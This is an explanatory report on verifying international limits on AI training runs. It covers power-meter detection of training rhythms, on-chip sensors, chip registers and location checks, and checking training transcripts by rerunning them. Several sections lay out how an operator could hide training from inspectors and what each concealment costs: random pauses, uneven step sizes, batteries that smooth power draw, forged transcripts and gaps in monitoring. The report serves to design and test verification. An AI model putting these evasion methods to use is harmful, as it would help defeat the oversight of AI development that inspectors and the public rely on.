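The Viterbi algorithm, a standard technique, finds the best of about 10^49 possible paths without trying them all. A training run leaves a continuous trail that the path can follow even as the trail drifts. Serving produces strong slots in scattered places, and the penalty for jumping between them outweighs the gain. In one example, a recording of serving scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

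The simulated site devotes 90% of its computing load to either one large training run or serving, and the rest to small training and fine-tuning jobs. The detector therefore has to distinguish the large run's rhythm from weaker ones. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of the recordings without the large run would cause a false alarm. The detector caught every large run when the frequency wandered by up to 0.4 hertz, and 96% of them when it wandered by 1.5 hertz, the most extreme case.

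### What the meter has to do

The meter must take at least two readings per second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading per second, the detection rate fell to 33%. With one-second averages, it fell to 32%, because averaging over a full cycle evens out the rise and fall in power. A meter that filters out fast fluctuations before sampling, as many instruments do, would need about 3.4 readings per second, twice the highest frequency the detector searches.

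These requirements are modest, but the utility meters in Parshall's grid search for hidden sites are far too slow to meet them. The inspector would therefore need a separate meter at the site boundary, with the operator's consent and protection against tampering. The much faster instruments that grid operators use to study disturbances might also detect the rhythm remotely. Ko and Zhu cite reports that link AI data centres to grid oscillations near 1 hertz, but Kimpson and colleagues tested only a meter at the site.

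The inspector also has to know what electrical equipment sits between the meter and the chips. When that equipment suppressed at least 90% of the fluctuations at 1.0 to 1.2 hertz, the detection rate fell to between 45% and 63%.

### What it costs to hide the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight kinds of concealment at 46 settings. At 43 of them, the detector still detected training in at least 95% of the five-minute recordings. Adding random pauses hid training in at most 24% of the recordings, at a setting that made training take 159% longer. Mixing the run with other training jobs hid none of the recordings, even when the run made up only 20% of the computing load. Chips behind a factory's meter, as in some of Parshall's scenarios, could account for an even smaller share of the power draw, and the factory's machines may also draw power in cycles.

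Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step hid most of the recordings. One form hid 55% and another 73%. Neither slows the chips, but the model learns less from the same computation. To measure the loss, Kimpson and colleagues trained a small language model with 30 million weights on 400 million tokens. The form that hid 55% needed 267% more computation to reach the same quality, and the form that hid 73% needed 93% more. With training settings tuned for it, the second form still needed 81% more. If the 93% figure held for the 100,000-chip run, it would take about 174 days instead of 90.

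A long run also gives the inspector many chances to detect it, but so does a long period of honest work to raise a false alarm. There are 288 five-minute recordings in a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean about three false alarms a day at every honest site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the recordings. For each one they calculate p, roughly the share of training-free recordings that score at least as high, and multiply a running total by

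1 ÷ (2√p).

The alarm goes off when the total exceeds 1,000. A recording that scores in the top 1% multiplies the total by 5, while one with a mid-range score multiplies it by about 0.7. The comparison set has 5,000 recordings made without training, and two recordings in a row that outscore all of them are enough to set off the alarm. If recordings from an honest site are independent of each other, the chance of a false alarm there stays below 0.1%, however long the inspector watches. Three false alarms occurred in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

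With this method, the detector took at most six hours to catch every run that used the 55% form. Of 200 runs that used the 73% form, it caught 44% within an hour and 87% within a day. Waiting longer would not help much with the remaining 13%, because for nearly all of them the evidence did not build up over time. An operator who used almost twice the computation would therefore have roughly a one-in-seven chance of never being caught by this meter.

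### Sensors next to the chip

Three studies used real hardware, all with sensors that would count as on-site. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the supply cables of an H200, a successor to the H100. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the counters built into Nvidia's chips, which report power draw, temperature, memory use and similar quantities. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson recorded an H200's current for many hours while the chip alternated between permitted and hidden work.

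| Study | Sensor | Data | Main result | Where it fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Clamp on the supply of one chip, 10 million readings per second | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings of 5 seconds, with 17 language models | 97% accuracy | 48–88% of training caught under an unfamiliar disguise |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in counters, one reading per second | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, with up to eight chips at once | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% under the hardest unfamiliar disguises |
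| Kimpson | Clamp on the supply of one chip, 200,000 readings per second | 23.4 hours with one small language model | At least 99.9% of training recordings flagged | Down to 0% when the reference recordings were flawed |

Gargiulo and Kulp had only one chip, so their method did not depend on the exchange of data between chips. At the end of each training step, a chip updates the model's weights. Memory speed limits this update, so the chip draws less power than during the main calculation. Serving involves no such update. Their classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, could recognise training on models that were not among those examples. It was still about 95% accurate when they kept only one reading in 256, which suggests that a much simpler sensor would be enough.

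The researchers also tested four disguises, which reduced training speed by 28–69%. A classifier that had learned from three of them caught at least 99% of training under the fourth, except when the fourth was a disguise that updates only a small part of the model and mixes these updates with a large amount of serving. Adding a rule that checks for the update itself raised detection of this disguise to at least 98% but caused some extra false alarms. This disguise would be better suited to adapting an existing model than to training a new one from scratch.

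Rahman and Tajdari tested many more disguises, covering 20 kinds over five rounds, and improved their classifier after each round. It did worst against disguises designed with knowledge of how an earlier version worked. When training ran on several chips, the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it, even under disguises absent from the classifier's own training data, because traffic between the chips gave it more clues. With training data from eight types of chip, it was at least 99.4% accurate on ordinary workloads on the ninth.

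The operator's own software reads the chips' built-in counters, so a dishonest operator could report invented values. The accuracy figures hold only if the chips have tamper-proof counters and a secure way to pass on the readings. An external meter could provide a partial check. In 49 tests on a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the counters with a plug-in power meter. The readings mostly agreed, but the meter also recorded extra power that some disguises used in other parts of the computer, which the chip's counters missed.

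Kimpson's detector learns what the operator's declared work looks like and flags anything different, so the inspector can build it without examples of disguised training. The declared work was serving (reading prompts and generating answers) and idling. On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 measurable episodes of training, each between 5 seconds and 4 minutes long, among declared serving. The detector caught every one, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Less than half an hour of that was serving and the rest was idling, so the false-alarm rate for a busy chip remains uncertain.

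An alarm from this detector shows only that the chip did something undeclared. The alarm was also on almost constantly when Kimpson ran undeclared work unrelated to AI. The method therefore suits an agreement under which operators must declare everything they run, and it depends on good reference recordings of that declared work. If the recordings leave out a declared activity, the detector raises constant alarms and the inspector will notice the mistake. It is more dangerous if the operator trains while the inspector is making the recordings. When training made up about 5% of the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed the best-hidden training completely and raised no extra alarms. Kimpson concludes that inspectors should supervise the recordings and later run known training on the chip to test the detector. Testing with ordinary training is not enough, because the faulty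 detector still caught it. The recordings should also cover several days, since a detector that used recordings from a single day flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days.

High accuracy in one of these studies may not carry over to another setting. Kimpson built two classifiers from Gargiulo and Kulp's published data and applied them to the new recordings. The classifier built with examples of disguised training labeled all prompt-reading as training. The one built without such examples made few of these errors but completely missed one of the three runs in which training and serving shared the chip.

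### From simulated sites to real ones

The studies on real hardware used at most eight chips, and the result for a whole site comes from synthetic data. Ko and Zhu based the training part of the simulation on published measurements, but they note that data from the newest data centres is not public. Kimpson and colleagues had to build the serving part themselves and have not compared it with real power recordings. The detector has to distinguish serving from training, so if real serving is more regular than in the simulation, the true false-alarm rate will be higher than 1%.

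It is also unclear whether the largest runs have a rhythm of about 1 hertz. The example run processes 52 trillion tokens in 7.776 million seconds, or about 6.7 million tokens per second. A training step of 20 million tokens would take three seconds, giving a rhythm of 0.33 hertz, which is only just within the range the detector searches. With 30 million tokens per step, the rhythm would fall to 0.22 hertz and the detector would miss it. An inspector can search lower frequencies, but only with longer pieces of recording, which make a wandering rhythm harder to follow.

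Recording power at the boundary of a real site while it trains models and while it serves them would settle both questions, provided the operator also logs which jobs ran when. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure a multi-chip training run with an external meter, but they don't yet have the equipment. Data centre operators already have such recordings and could release them.

Measuring the penalty for hiding a training run would take a different experiment. The 93% figure comes from a model with about one thirty-thousandth as many weights as the model in the example run, and large models may tolerate uneven steps better or worse. Repeating the comparison at several larger sizes would show whether the penalty shrinks as models grow.

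### Batteries and smoothing software

An operator can also remove the rhythm from the site's power draw without changing the training. A battery or capacitor bank could supply power while the chips calculate and recharge while they exchange data, so a meter outside would record a steady load. Complete smoothing would erase the signal, but Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate it.

The store would not have to hold much energy. If the load swings by D, calculation takes up a share r of each cycle and the cycle lasts T seconds, the store has to supply

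energy per cycle = D × r × (1 − r) × T.

For the example run, with a swing of 38 MW, a share of 70% and a one-second cycle, this gives about 8 megajoules, or 2.2 kilowatt-hours, which an average American household uses in two hours. The electronics are the expensive part, because they must handle tens of megawatts. The store would charge and discharge almost eight million times in 90 days, and *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) notes that such repeated cycling can wear batteries out faster.

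Honest operators may have to install smoothing equipment that would defeat the inspector's meter, so having it is not evidence of cheating. Large power swings can disturb the grid, and *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes grid-connection requirements that limit how much a data centre's load may oscillate. Some operators already use software instead. The operator of the 100 MW cluster mentioned earlier gives chips extra work during pauses to keep their power draw up. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the detector caught every run at every level of extra work they tried, but they have not tested it on a site with working smoothing software.

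If a site uses an energy store to smooth its power draw, an inspector could place a meter between the store and the chips, or on the store itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the store serves a whole building or row of machines, this requires some access to the site's electrical system. If the store is inside the server racks, the meter has to go there too, and the inspector can no longer measure from the site's boundary. Researchers could find out how much of the training rhythm remains visible after smoothing by taking simultaneous readings on both sides of the equipment at a site that already has it.

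### Other work with a regular cycle

The meter can detect a rhythm, but loads other than training can produce one too. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five such loads, including a repetitive calculation unrelated to AI, a regular stream of requests to a finished model, and a chip's own power controller switching up and down. They also tried three classifiers that were more elaborate, and each flagged all five loads as training at least 97% of the time. A better classifier would not solve this, because if two loads produce the same power recording, no one can tell them apart from the recording alone.

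Some of these loads should matter less at a large site. The power controllers on separate chips aren't synchronised, so their combined power swing grows only with the square root of the number of chips, while the swing from training grows in proportion to the number of chips. With 100,000 chips, the controllers' swing should be about 316 times weaker relative to training than on a single chip. This reasoning doesn't apply to serving work that is synchronised, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight.

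Gravitational-wave researchers keep lists of the frequencies at which their own instruments produce false signals, and an inspector could compile a similar list for each site. But compiling it would require access to the equipment, and an operator who knew the list might be able to exploit it. An alarm is therefore best treated as a reason to investigate, like an anomaly in nuclear safeguards. An alarm also can't show how large the run is. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same three researchers found that a site's total energy use puts only a weak limit on the number of operations.

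The real false-alarm rate is unknown. Inspectors could estimate it by running the detector for several weeks at data centres known not to train large models, preferably with a mixture of serving, batch processing and scientific computing among them. At a rate of 0.1% per site, monitoring 1,325 honest sites would produce one or two false alarms. If 5% of the sites had a regular cycle that resembled training, there would be about 66 false alarms.

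### Reinforcement learning

None of these studies tested reinforcement learning, which combines weight updates with generating attempts. Generating attempts looks much like serving. If all chips generate for several minutes and then briefly update, the rhythm might appear only in short bursts. The site detector averages its score over five minutes, so long stretches without a rhythm could pull the score below the threshold. If some chips generate while others update, the rhythm would be continuous but weaker. This resembles the simulations in which the run made up only 20% of the load, although the rest of the load in those simulations was other training rather than generation.

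A sensor on each chip would probably do better than a meter at the site boundary. In Kimpson's experiment, hidden training episodes alternated with serving, as updates and generation do in reinforcement learning, and the detector caught even those that lasted only five seconds. But Kimpson used a small model on one chip, and the training was ordinary rather than reinforcement learning. To test whether a boundary meter could detect reinforcement learning, experimenters could record the power draw of a real run and log when each update took place. They would need to vary the share of time spent on generation to find the point at which the site becomes indistinguishable from one that only serves users.

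## Continuity of knowledge over chips, weights and records

An inspector's count of chips is only certain at the time of the count, because the operator could move some the next day. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with uranium. They can't measure everything every day, so they seal or watch what they have already measured. Continuity of knowledge is the unbroken record showing that nobody has disturbed the material, which means the old measurement still holds.

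### What a seal adds to a measurement

Finch, Chernikova and colleagues, in *Containment & Surveillance and Canister ID Applied to the Final Disposal*, define continuity of knowledge as uninterrupted and authentic information from which the IAEA can conclude that nobody is diverting nuclear material. They stress that inspectors must attain it, normally by taking a measurement, before they can maintain it with a seal or camera. If an inspector finds 50 kg of uranium in a container and seals it, an intact seal a year later shows that the container still holds 50 kg. If nobody measured the contents first, the intact seal shows only that they have not changed.

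A seal does little to stop anyone from opening a container, but it leaves evidence if they do. The simplest type is a wire loop that ends in a numbered metal body with unique markings. Inspectors examine the seal, the wire and the container, because someone could cut into the container and leave the seal intact. Electronic seals send pulses of light around a fibre-optic loop and record the time and length of every opening. Server racks would need this type, because technicians regularly open them to replace failed parts.

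Cameras cover places where people have to move things. The IAEA uses more than 20,000 seals and about 1,500 cameras worldwide. At a data centre, seals and cameras would both count as on-site tools, although some could send data out of the building.

A broken seal or a failed camera doesn't prove that anything is missing. According to *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge*, how much confidence inspectors lose before they can measure again depends on factors such as the time since the last measurement, the other surveillance in place and what they know about how the equipment can fail.

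Spent fuel in an underground repository is an exception because nobody can measure it again once the repository is closed, so Finch and colleagues recommend several independent kinds of monitoring at every access point. The same advice applies to computation, because nobody can measure it afterwards either.

### Iran since 2021

Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran let the IAEA monitor its production of centrifuges as well as its nuclear material. The agency has had no access to the centrifuge workshops since February 2021. In June 2022, Iran removed all the surveillance and monitoring equipment the agency had installed under the agreement. According to the IAEA (2025), the agency lost continuity of knowledge over Iran's centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate as a result, and will not be able to restore it. Inspectors could still count every centrifuge Iran showed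 them but could not tell whether the workshops had made others.

The agency could still inspect Iran's enriched uranium until Israel attacked the country's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw its inspectors. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on the day of the first attack Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this more highly enriched uranium. At 60%, 440.9 kg of uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

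Since then, the IAEA has been unable to say how much of the stockpile exists or where it is. Its timeliness goal for highly enriched uranium is one month, and by mid-November 2026 the gap had lasted 17 months. Iran agreed to a procedure for new inspections in September 2025 but cancelled it ten weeks later. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), inspectors have visited the Bushehr power plant but not the bombed sites, and Iran refuses to discuss monitoring while the United States threatens further attacks.

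Satellite images have helped only a little. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The images could not show whether the vehicles carried any of the uranium away.

The IAEA never had continuity of knowledge over a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

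If Iran readmits the inspectors, they can weigh and analyse the uranium it presents. A total close to 440.9 kg would largely close the gap in the agency's knowledge of the most enriched part of the stockpile. If they found only 400 kg, the rest might be under the rubble or in a secret store. This check depends on a measurement from before the gap, which the agency has for the uranium but not for any centrifuges made since 2021.

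### A register of chips

Like centrifuges, AI chips are manufactured objects that inspectors can count. Chips have the advantage that few companies make them and each has a serial number. Scher and Thiergart propose locating the chips once, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then keeping them under watch. They consider this more reliable than looking for secret data centres, partly because a single training run can be distributed across many sites.

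A register would list each chip's serial number, owner and location, and record every transfer. The manufacturer's sales records could provide the first entries without the operator's consent, but checking that the chips are at their listed locations requires visits. An inspector can check a random sample of serial numbers instead of all 100,000 chips at the example site, as with the sampled projects in a compute disclosure. If 5% of the chips are missing, asking to see 59 gives a 95% chance of discovering at least one missing chip. If 1% are missing, the inspector needs to ask for 299 to have the same chance. These sample sizes hardly depend on the size of the site, so an inspector could restore confidence in a chip count within days of a gap in monitoring, provided the register was complete beforehand.

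A plant that has lost uranium might borrow some from another plant for the day of the inspection. The IAEA guards against this by inspecting both at about the same time. Serial numbers make this kind of borrowing harder with chips, as long as nobody can give two chips the same identity.

Broken chips are a bigger accounting problem because an operator could report working chips as scrapped, much as a nuclear plant could write off missing material as waste. If 1% of the chips at the example site were falsely reported as scrapped and kept working elsewhere, those 1,000 chips could perform about 3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, three times the limit in the draft treaty. The inspector would therefore need to see the broken chips or watch them being destroyed.

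Existing controls already fail to track many chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found Nvidia chips worth $1 billion reached China in three months despite American export controls. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, $1 billion would buy 32,000 H100s, enough to complete a training run at California's compute threshold in 90 days. Smugglers probably charge more, so the real number may be lower. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, reported in September that restricted chips were still getting past the controls, through routes such as Southeast Asia and university purchases.

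American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some chip shipments, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices are one of the few ways to follow chips without the recipient's consent, but they are designed to catch smugglers during shipping, not to monitor chips over years of use.

### Finding a chip by the delay of its reply

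Chips in use could instead report to the inspector over the internet. Satellite navigation won't work for this, because the signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. Most proposals use the delay of a signal:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message.
2. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that is stored inside it.
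3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.

The signal has to travel both ways, so the chip can't be farther from the server than

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a server in Kuala Lumpur sends a message to a chip and receives the reply 5 milliseconds later, the chip is within 500 km, or within 750 km even if the signal travelled at the full speed of light. Mainland China is about 2,000 km away, so the chip isn't there. An operator can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. A slow network can also delay a reply, so a late one doesn't prove that the chip was smuggled.

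Much of the technology exists. According to Transformer, developers have demonstrated the method on H100s, using ordinary cloud servers as landmarks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million per year in total. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining such a system with a central chip register.

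CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, also prefers this method to other remote ones, with physical inspections to follow up on suspicious results. But it warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention, and it expects them to mainly produce leads and raise smugglers' costs.

Someone who extracted the secret key from a chip could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. To reduce this risk, Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, identify a chip by characteristics of its hardware instead of a stored key. They recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that such hardware should be held to the standard of an IAEA seal, which can be breakable as long as tampering leaves evidence.

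An inspector can run a location check from another country, but it counts here as a boundary method because the operator has to let the chip respond. If a chip stops responding, the inspector has to find out whether it is broken, disconnected or stolen.

The method is also better suited to enforcing export controls than to verifying limits on training. A result accurate to a few hundred kilometres can show that a chip is not in China, but it can't distinguish a registered data centre from a hidden one in the same city. Tech Policy Press points out that a chip in Singapore might serve an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Inspectors would still need visits, seals or cameras to tie chips to a particular building.

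### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, is the main American proposal to require location checks. It was still a bill in November 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes it as one of three chip-security bills that might become part of the annual defence act, whose final text was expected in December.

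The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export or transfer within foreign countries (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Chipmakers would have a year to comply, up from 180 days in the original bill. The mechanism could be signal-delay checks or periodic audits at the customer's site, and the Commerce Department would choose. Rehman objects that periodic audits may be predictable, which would give a customer time to hide evidence. A training treaty would need broader coverage in any case, because the bill doesn't apply to chips that stay in the United States.

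The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him the company could meet it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

### Copies of the weights

Copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged, unlike taking uranium out of a sealed container, which leaves less inside. An inspector could therefore keep a disk with the weights in a sealed safe for years and learn nothing about how many other copies exist.

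Copying is also fast. The model in the example run takes up two terabytes, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Copying it takes less than three minutes over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, which is ordinary inside a data centre, and about two days at 100 megabits per second. To keep continuity of knowledge over the weights, an inspector would have to know that no copy had left the building since training began. A gap of a few minutes would break that continuity, and no later inspection could restore it, because nobody can prove that no copy exists elsewhere.

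Scher and Thiergart see promise in using strong security to keep weights inside a data centre and then monitoring that data centre closely. This seems feasible during training, at least at a single site, because very little data needs to leave. It becomes harder once the site serves customers. At 40% utilisation, the 100,000 chips could produce at most about 20 million tokens per second. At that rate and four bytes per token, the answers sent to customers in seven hours would contain as much data as the weights. The inspector therefore can't rely on the volume of outgoing traffic and would need to know its contents, which raises privacy problems for customers.

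An inspector who has lost track of the weights can still track the chips, because nobody can run a copy of the model without loading it onto enough hardware. At two bytes per weight, the example model needs the memory of 25 H100s, which is more than the draft treaty would let anyone own without registration. But at one byte per weight, a common format for finished models, it would fit into the 16 H100s that the treaty would allow.

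### What a commitment preserves

Logs, training data and checkpoints are files too, but for these the inspector worries less about extra copies than about later changes. A commitment, the short code that the operator hands over early, guards against such changes. A public function, H, computes the code from the file, and the operator can link several codes in a chain:

new code = H(previous code, new file).

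Each code then depends on all the earlier files. If the inspector has the latest code, the operator can't alter, remove or insert an earlier entry without detection.

The code doesn't show whether the log was accurate to begin with, just as a seal on an unweighed container doesn't show whether the contents were right. If 5,000 chips worked on a secret model and the log records them as idle, the false log still gets a valid code. The code is useful because the operator can't change the log when other evidence turns up.

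Nuclear inspectors use the same idea. They sometimes seal material that nobody has measured yet, to "freeze" it until they can measure it. At some fuel factories, the operator also submits operating data to an electronic mailbox in near real time, and inspectors arrive at random times with little notice. Because the data is already in the mailbox, the operator can't adjust it to fit what the inspectors will see.

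For AI, the operator could hand over a code for its logs every hour. The inspector would later pick some hours at random and compare the logs with readings from a separate meter, or have part of the recorded training repeated on a trusted cluster. A longer interval between codes gives the operator more time to invent a record before it becomes fixed. An operator who hands over one code at the end of a 90-day run has had 90 days to prepare a false account.

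### A cluster unmonitored for three weeks

Suppose that all monitoring at the example site fails for 21 days during the declared run, and that the operator hands over no codes in that time. The chips could have performed

100,000 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 0.40 × 1,814,400 seconds ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 operations.

That is seven times the European threshold and a little below the Californian one. But the inspector doesn't know that utilisation was 40%, or that the chips used 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers the H100's peak rate doubles, and so could the total:

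| Utilisation | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 6.4 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 40% | 7.3 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| 50% | 9.1 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^26 |

The inspector therefore can't rule out a secret run above California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

The chips are the easiest part to check. The inspector can sample serial numbers as described above and confirm that the chips are there now. Some could have been used elsewhere and returned, but this does not change the total computation they could have performed.

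Inspectors can use electricity records to test a claim that the chips were idle. At full load the site uses about 80,000 megawatt-hours in 21 days, so a utility bill for that amount would contradict the claim. The bill wouldn't show whether the chips were continuing the declared run or doing a secret one.

The declared run offers a better test, because a secret run on the same chips would have delayed it. Twenty-one days are 23% of a 90-day run. The inspector already has the code for the last checkpoint before the gap, so the operator can't understate how far the run had progressed by then. If the first checkpoint after the gap is three weeks further along, and repeating samples of the training confirms that progress, most of the chips' time is accounted for. With utilisation uncertain by 12.5%, as in the compute balance, about 9 × 10^24 operations remain in doubt, just under the European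 threshold.

This works only if the operator didn't do the missing training on other chips and the site was in the middle of a long run. A cloud company serving thousands of customers would have no such series of checkpoints to show. None of this would reveal whether somebody copied the weights during the three weeks.

The rules could settle in advance how to treat whatever remains unexplained, for example by assuming that the operator used all of it for restricted training. An honest operator would then have a strong reason to keep the monitoring equipment working, but it would also be held responsible for failures that were not its fault.

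The sooner inspectors notice and repair a monitoring failure, the less computation goes unobserved. Some IAEA instruments regularly send data on their own condition so that technicians can repair them in time. If an inspector restored monitoring at the example site within a day, the chips could have performed only about 3.5 × 10^24 operations unobserved. But short gaps add up, because an operator can continue a secret run from a checkpoint during the next failure. To keep the unobserved total below 10^25 operations over 90 days, monitoring could fail for a total of no more than 2.9 days, or about 3% of the time. Over a year, the limit would be 0.8%.

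A counter inside each chip could cover such gaps if it kept a running total of operations that nobody could reset without leaving evidence. The inspector would read it before and after each gap, like the mileage on a rental car. According to Ansari, the H100's built-in counters already track operations, but its makers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough.

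## Checking that a declared run produced a given model

An operator who has handed over codes for its logs and checkpoints can't change those files later, but the codes would be just as valid if the files were false from the start. An inspector can check whether the declared training happened by having part of it rerun. Training suits this check because each step follows from the one before. Anyone with suitable chips can calculate what the weights should have been at eleven o'clock from the weights at ten, the training program and the text used for training in between.

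### The training transcript

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that operators of large chip clusters keep a training transcript for every model they train. It consists of the training data, the settings of the training program and the checkpoints saved along the way. An inspector could use it as follows:

1. During the run, the operator saves checkpoints at regular intervals and gives the inspector a commitment to each one, to the program and to the data used since the last checkpoint.
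2. The inspector then picks some segments at random. A segment is the stretch of training between two neighbouring checkpoints.
3. The operator loads the files for these segments onto a trusted cluster outside the facility. The cluster recomputes the codes to confirm that they are the files the operator committed to.
4. The cluster repeats the training in each segment and compares the weights it reaches with the operator's next checkpoint.
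5. The cluster reports whether they match.

This is a boundary method because the inspector never enters the data centre. But the operator's weights, data and code all have to leave it, so both sides must secure the cluster. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters as work still to be done.

The inspector also needs to check the first and last weights in the transcript. The initial weights should be random numbers that the cluster can regenerate from an agreed starting value. If it can't, the run might have begun from an undeclared earlier model, and the inspector would have to look in the weights for evidence of that. The code of the last checkpoint has to match the model that the operator released or submitted for testing.

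If the segments match, the cluster can use the same files to check other properties of the run. Scher and Thiergart write that partial re-running can verify practically all properties of a training run. Shavit's examples include whether the training text contained code for attacking computers and what share of the steps used reinforcement learning. The cluster can also count the weights and tokens and use them to calculate the number of operations, so the example run's figure of 3.1 × 10^26 would no longer depend on the operator's claim.

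### Making transcripts harder to forge

The idea goes back to *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which lets someone prove that they did the work of training a model. It treats a forgery as a threat only if it takes less computation than the real training did. That makes sense for a thief who wants credit for a model without training it, but a state that had trained a model on forbidden data might be willing to use more computation to forge a transcript than it had used for the run. Shavit therefore set the stricter requirement that no other valid transcript could have led to the same weights.

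Researchers forged transcripts that passed early versions of the check, and later versions add several obstacles to forgery. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) supplements the repetition of training with tests that take little enough compute to run on every segment. Inspectors can look for segments in which the weights moved unusually far or the model's error on held-back text suddenly changed. They can also test whether a checkpoint is better at predicting the text declared just before it, since a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. If the checkpoint shows no such effect, the declaration is suspect.

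The memory test is better at finding declared text that the operator left out of training than undeclared text that the operator added. Liu and Sharma point out in *Training Witnesses* (2026) that a model can show the right traces of all the declared text even if it also trained on something else.

*SciCheck* (2026) adds a requirement that the random choice of segments depend on a number that doesn't exist until the operator has committed, such as the code of the next block in a public ledger, so nobody can prepare only the segments that the inspector will pick. *OVIG* (2026) requires each segment to end with the same committed file that starts the next, which prevents an operator from assembling segments that are each correct but don't join up.

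Liu and Sharma go further and record every update to the weights. A protected program runs next to the training software, signs a short fingerprint of the weights before and after each update, and has a small random share of the updates repeated. It makes the fingerprint by multiplying the weights by a fixed set of vectors and computing a code from the much smaller result. A change that left this result the same would have to alter many weights, which makes it easier to catch when the update is repeated.

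In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, this increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%. A 19% increase would add 17 days to the 90-day example run, which is expensive on 100,000 chips. The practical version also assumes that the operator can't break into the protected program, which runs on the operator's own machines. Liu and Sharma designed it to help scientists trust each other's results, but the assumption is less safe when the operator is a state's intelligence service.

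### What 300 random checks can find

The sampling works as it does for missing chips. If 1% of the segments are false, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95% chance of finding at least one, however long the run is. The length of each segment does affect how much work the checks take and how much storage the operator needs. For each weight, training software keeps a precise copy and two running averages, which take up about 12 bytes in total, so a full checkpoint of the trillion-weight example model is 12 terabytes. The next table shows what 300 checks would involve for the 90-day run if the trusted cluster has 1,000 H100s and works as efficiently as the original site.

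| Time between checkpoints | Segments | Share of the run repeated | Time on the trusted cluster | Storage for all checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2,160 | 14% | 3.4 years | 26 petabytes |
| 10 minutes | 12,960 | 2.3% | 7 months | 160 petabytes |
| 1 minute | 129,600 | 0.23% | 3 weeks | 1,600 petabytes |
| 3 seconds (one training step) | 2.6 million | 0.012% | 25 hours | 31,000 petabytes |

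Hourly checkpoints are easy to store but take far too long to check, while checkpoints after every step are quick to check but take up too much storage. *SciCheck* reduces the storage by having the operator commit at the end of each pass through the training data, draw the segments to be checked and delete the rest. Large language models see most of their training text only once or a few times, so a daily draw would be more practical for them. With a checkpoint every minute, the operator would then need room for about 17 petabytes at a time, plus the segments already drawn. But once the rest of a day's checkpoints are deleted, an inspector who becomes suspicious a month later can't choose new segments from that day.

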